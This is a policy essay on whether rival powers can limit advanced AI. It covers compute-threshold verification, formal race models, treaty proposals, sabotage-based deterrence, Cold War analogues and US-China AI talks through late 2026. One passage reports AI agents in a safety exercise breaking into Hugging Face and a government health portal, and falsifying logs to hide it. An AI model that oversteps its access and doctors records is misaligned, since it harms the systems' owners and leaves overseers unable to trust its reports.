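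Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which would take nearly two years at the usual rate. A treaty could lower its limit every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller sites, and eventually home computers.

Copying is a further problem. A stolen warhead leaves a gap in the stockpile, but Shavit points out that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them undetectably. People can then run the model, or retrain it for a new purpose, on far fewer chips than the original training required. An agreement on training can therefore delay dangerous models but do little about those that already exist.

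### Trading safety for speed

Developers who fear an accident may still take risks to avoid coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

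A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse ÷ μ. But it would have won 1 time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

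s = μ ÷ (en),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas is:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column of the table, and adding teams can increase it. With five teams that know nothing, the risk is 80 per cent at an enmity of 1 and 60 per cent at 0.5. These percentages follow from simple assumptions and are not forecasts.

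In a model of an AI race, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0.75, a team with a lead of 0.15 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while one with a lead of 0.6 chooses 0.8. Whether information is dangerous therefore depends partly on how close the rivals turn out to be. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have also studied the dangers of information in international technology races. The model seems to count against inspections, but its teams cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to race. Where agreements are possible, inspectors who showed that a rival had stopped would give a government a reason to stop as well.

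Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that laboratory participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. Volunteers in an experiment are not running a national programme, but the result is a reason not to assume that a government in second place will be cautious.

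### Does a shared danger change the game?

Whereas a state that builds nuclear weapons mostly endangers other countries, one that loses control of a powerful AI might endanger everyone, including itself. This shared risk could turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. Now suppose that any race ends in a disaster with probability q, and that a disaster is worth −6 to both states. Racing alone is then worth

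4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q.

This is less than 3 if q is above 10 per cent, so mutual restraint becomes each state's favourite outcome. Each still needs some confidence that the other will hold back.

| Chance of disaster | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed for restraint | Confidence needed if losing the race is also worth −6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 3.5 | No level is enough | No level is enough |
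| 15% | 2.5 | 77% | 93% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 41% | 74% |

If a state is sure that its rival will race, the shared danger does not restrain it. Racing is then worth 2(1 − q) − 6q and holding back is worth −6q. The −6q appears in both, so making the disaster worse does not change the state's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. The danger can restrain a state if a second racer adds enough to it. If one racer created a 15 per cent risk, a state would do better to hold back alone if two racers raised the risk above about 36 per cent.

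In other models, too, the outcome depends on the size of the danger. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot see clearly whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, and treats the advantage of winning as one of the main variables.

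An agreement requires both governments to believe in the danger. If government A puts the risk at 15 per cent and government B puts it at 5, B prefers to race alone, and A should expect it to. Better inspections would only confirm this, so persuading B of the risk might do more for an agreement than inspecting its data centres. But B may suspect that A is exaggerating the risk to slow B down.

### A treaty to stop

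Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Their draft treaty would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites;
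- restrict research that would make AI more capable or cheating easier to hide.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern the treaty together. Existing models could stay in use, and companies could keep developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades.

The paper concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement. But it argues that leaders would find even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable if they understood it, and that governments could begin with transparency measures. The argument depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which experts disagree about.

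Many critics would prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that more chips spread around the world with every year of delay. Their case is strengthened by the fact that a given ability keeps getting cheaper to develop, so a limit that satellites can help verify today may be unverifiable in a few years.

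The ban on research is harder to defend. It would require governments to track thousands or tens of thousands of scientists and decide which ideas they may pursue. Scher and colleagues dislike this too, but see no other way to stop efficiency gains from defeating the limit. They respond to the charge that the ban invites authoritarian rule by arguing that a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is near. If it isn't, the surveillance would be a heavy burden with little benefit.

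The draft also relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting a violator's projects. The United States and China together could probably impose these measures on most other countries, but they could not easily impose them on each other. Baruch's demand for swift punishment ran into the same difficulty in 1946.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect restraint to come from threats. They argue that a great power would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because a rival's superintelligence would endanger that power's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. If every government expected this, none would try for a decisive lead. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

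A state could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI development without a treaty or inspectors, starting with cyberattacks and escalating to the destruction of data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These are weak precedents for attacking China or the United States, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, Germany was already at war with the Allies, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

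For MAIM to be stable, each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Suppose a rival's success would do a state 10 units of harm, and the risk of escalation from a cyberattack counts as 3. If the attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, it prevents 5 units of expected harm, which exceeds the risk, so the threat is believable. If the rival spreads its chips over many guarded sites and the chance falls to 20 per cent, the attack prevents only 2 units and the threat is no longer believable. Missiles might work better, but firing them at a nuclear power could bring far more than 10 units of harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise this objection in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that sabotage may become infeasible and leave only an unstable threat of physical attack.

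A supporter could reply that even a modest chance of losing a very expensive data centre to sabotage may discourage a government. That is plausible for a few huge sites. But no obvious line separates ordinary AI research from a bid for dominance, so a government might be attacked for a project it considered harmless. Spreading chips out to protect them would also make a later treaty harder to verify.

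### Leading first

Others think the safest course is for their own country to win the race to build advanced AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all mental tasks. The reasoning, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is that if China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint only gives China the lead.

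*Racing to the Precipice* offers some support, because a team with a bigger lead can be more careful without falling behind. But the lead has to be long enough to be useful. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The leader must also choose to use its lead to work on safety rather than try to extend it.

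Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that an American crash programme would typically lead to extreme escalation.

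The nuclear record gives little support to the argument that a lead in AI would let Washington negotiate better terms later. Moscow rejected American proposals while it was far behind and accepted a freeze only after it had caught up. A country about to win an AI race would also have trouble reassuring the loser. It could promise to share the benefits or use its advantage only for defence, but the promise would face the same commitment problem as Reagan's offer to share missile defences.

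## What can rivals do about AI without a binding treaty?

Inspectors cannot yet verify most limits on AI, and neither the United States nor China has offered to stop its companies from building more capable systems. The two governments can still try to keep an accident from turning into a war. The United States and the Soviet Union did so with a hotline, rules for their navies and matching cuts in short-range nuclear weapons.

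### A line between two capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to link Washington and Moscow by teletype, a machine that sends and prints typed messages. They preferred writing to speech because it leaves time to translate and think. The machines encrypted each message with a random tape that both ends used only once, so neither government had to reveal its own codes.

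The hotline was much easier to agree on than a test ban, which was then stalled over the number of inspections. The hotline took away no weapons, required no inspectors and did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Both sides preferred almost any version to none, so they had little to haggle over.

During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to the ship's aid. But leaders can also lie over a hotline. In December 1979, just after Soviet troops had killed the Afghan president, Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

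A hotline is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, commanders promised not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships or manoeuvre through its formations, and to signal their intentions and give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies would meet every year to review complaints.

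Neither navy had to give up a ship, and a captain could see most violations from the bridge. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the negotiators left it out. Like the hotline agreement, this was a formal agreement between governments that did not need Senate approval.

Dangerous encounters became less common after the 1972 agreement. But in February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet territorial waters. The agreement helped reduce accidents and reckless behavior by captains, but it did not prevent a collision that one government intended.

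The United States and China have had similar, non-binding rules since 2014. Their navies reviewed them in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China had suspended these meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, and its pilots probably took risks to discourage them.

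### Cuts without a treaty

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union eight days later. These promises, and others that Boris Yeltsin added in January 1992, became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. By contrast, the START I treaty, signed in July 1991, took the two governments nine years to negotiate.

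Bush was in a hurry because Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union might break up with thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. He could act quickly because he did not have to negotiate terms with anyone. Each president chose weapons his own side could spare. NATO, for example, had little further use for nuclear artillery shells now that Soviet forces were leaving Eastern Europe.

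The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads, but neither had promised to exchange data or admit inspectors. Nobody outside Russia can confirm how many warheads it destroyed, and American officials have since said that it did not keep all its promises. No treaty prevented Russia from moving short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus, as Putin said in 2023 that it had done, or prevents the United States from developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, which would reverse part of what Bush did.

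### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

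United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in September. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers that name for AI and wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Mint reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This difference did no harm because both governments meant the same technology, but they could more easily disagree about what counts as an "incident", which neither text defined.

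Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of the three-way nuclear declaration. Trump said afterwards that both favoured safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

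The main result of the talks was an understanding about human control of military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. Accounts also differ on what humans must control.

| Date | Who gave the account | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
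| 19 November 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese account | AI in general |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent | "Any military decisions" that AI makes |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, in the same interview | The launch of a "major military operation" |

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent giving two versions of the agreement, which would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets. This would satisfy the second version, because a human launched the operation. The first would presumably also require a human to help choose the targets. Xi's words, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), are too general to settle which version applies.

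*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Monitoring it would be much harder than monitoring the naval rules. A captain can see a gun pointing at his ship, but nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it in half a second.

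Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is doubtful, because a human check slows decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). If each side suspects the other of skipping the human check, both have a reason to skip it.

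United Daily News reported that officials would hold the second round of the AI dialogue on 27 November. At the end of the month, no results were public, and the incident channel still had no published definition or procedure.

### What an incident channel needs

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were built on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. VOA reports that they falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

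A government can only report AI incidents that it knows about. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, American officials could have truthfully denied knowing of any American attack for a week. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. California has had such a requirement since January 2026, but companies there report to a state emergency office, which has no role in diplomacy with China.

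Speed matters because an early warning is much more convincing than a later denial. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. When asked, Washington says it was an accident. If an innocent government would say this 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 60 per cent of the time, China's estimate should fall only to 22 per cent. Now suppose Washington had reported the agent before China found it. If an innocent government would do that half the time and a guilty one 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall from 30 per cent to 4 per cent.

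The governments also have to agree on what to report. Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent could be enough to require a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer reports, but many would arrive after the damage, while Triolo's would give earlier warning but important reports might get lost among trivial ones. A compromise would set a low threshold for sensitive targets, such as hospitals and power grids, and a high one for everything else. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that word of incidents involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

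Each message also reveals information to the other side. To explain how an agent got into a Chinese network, the United States might have to describe a software flaw that exists in American networks too. China would need those details to repair its own system, but could also use them to attack. The hotline's single-use tapes avoided a similar problem, but they protected only the codes, and here the message itself is sensitive. Officials could begin with basic facts, such as which systems an agent had reached and whether it was still running, and wait to describe the flaw until both sides had fixed it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information.

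The channel might still not stay open in a crisis. China has previously cut off military talks to show displeasure, and an AI incident could easily coincide with a dispute over Taiwan. Governments might be less tempted to suspend the channel if it were run by separate technical staff who tested it regularly and knew their counterparts, but a government could still order its staff not to answer.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

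Many other governments want binding rules on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They have discussed the issue for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, although Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block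 a proposal.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate leaves a treaty possible, but the countries that blocked negotiations this time can do so again in 2028.

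In October, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where decisions need only a majority. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and for nuclear weapons in 2017. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons without them might still influence what other armies buy, but it would not limit the countries most able to build such weapons.

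A separate series of summits on military AI produces only nonbinding texts, and the United States and China have stopped endorsing those too. Both supported a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither signed the text in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 governments present did.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments on civilian AI. The panel can publish assessments but cannot make rules, and it does not cover military uses. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials said the UN had no business governing AI. In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of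 AI, according to VOA.

### Calls to slow down, and the wish to stay ahead

Some of the people building AI want governments to do more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. AI company employees also called for international pacing in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to change course.

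Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. Like the promises Bush and Gorbachev exchanged in 1991, such pledges can be made quickly but can also be withdrawn. Outside evaluators would at least let others check whether a company keeps its pledge, which nobody could do with the 1991 promises. But both companies are American, and neither can make commitments for Chinese developers.

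Amodei's later steps would require the United States to accept some limit on its lead. Bessent said on 20 November that "we must stay ahead" in the AI race and that continued progress by American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At a press conference that day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and also said that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd reports. Four days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China objected to the tighter restrictions.

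A government can want both to lead in AI and to prevent accidents. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. But that confidence also gives him less reason to accept limits. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives Beijing a reason to wait too. He thinks the September agreements may already be near the most the relationship allows.

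### Whether weak cooperation leads to limits

Negotiators initialled the test ban five weeks after the hotline agreement, and the Incidents at Sea agreement came one day before SALT I and the ABM Treaty. This timing seems encouraging, but it does not show that the earlier agreements led to the later ones. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting a hotline and a test ban, and Nixon and Brezhnev wanted a summit in 1972 with several agreements to sign.

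Weak measures have a less encouraging record of leading to binding limits on the same ships and weapons. Washington and Moscow followed the naval rules for decades but never limited the ordinary warships involved. They never turned their 1991 promises on short-range weapons into a treaty, and those weapons later became one of the main American objections to renewing New START's limits. Governments may have settled for weak measures because a treaty was already unattainable, or the measures may have made a treaty seem less urgent.

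Fearon's model shows how the second could happen. In the earlier example, two states that each lost 0.2 a year without an agreement held out for eight years on average. If a hotline or an incident channel halved that loss, the average wait would rise to ten years. Neither state would be better off, because the longer wait would offset the smaller yearly loss.

That argument leaves out the main reason for having a channel, which is to prevent an accidental war. In the model, disagreement causes a steady yearly loss, but an accidental war could end the negotiations and do much other damage. The model also assumes that the states could enforce a deal. They cannot yet enforce most limits on AI, so a channel is unlikely to be delaying a treaty that they could otherwise sign today. A more immediate danger is that leaders who can telephone each other after an accident will take more risks. But if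 a channel cut an incident's chance of escalating from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, there would have to be two and a half times as many incidents to cancel the benefit.

Weak cooperation is therefore probably worth having, but it will lead to limits only if it gives governments new abilities. A promise of human control that nobody can check does not do this. An incident channel might, because companies would have to tell their governments what their systems had done, and governments would need staff who could understand the reports. Governments would need much the same abilities to enforce a limit on training. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could put such rules into its own law without a treaty, and the two could then compare results.
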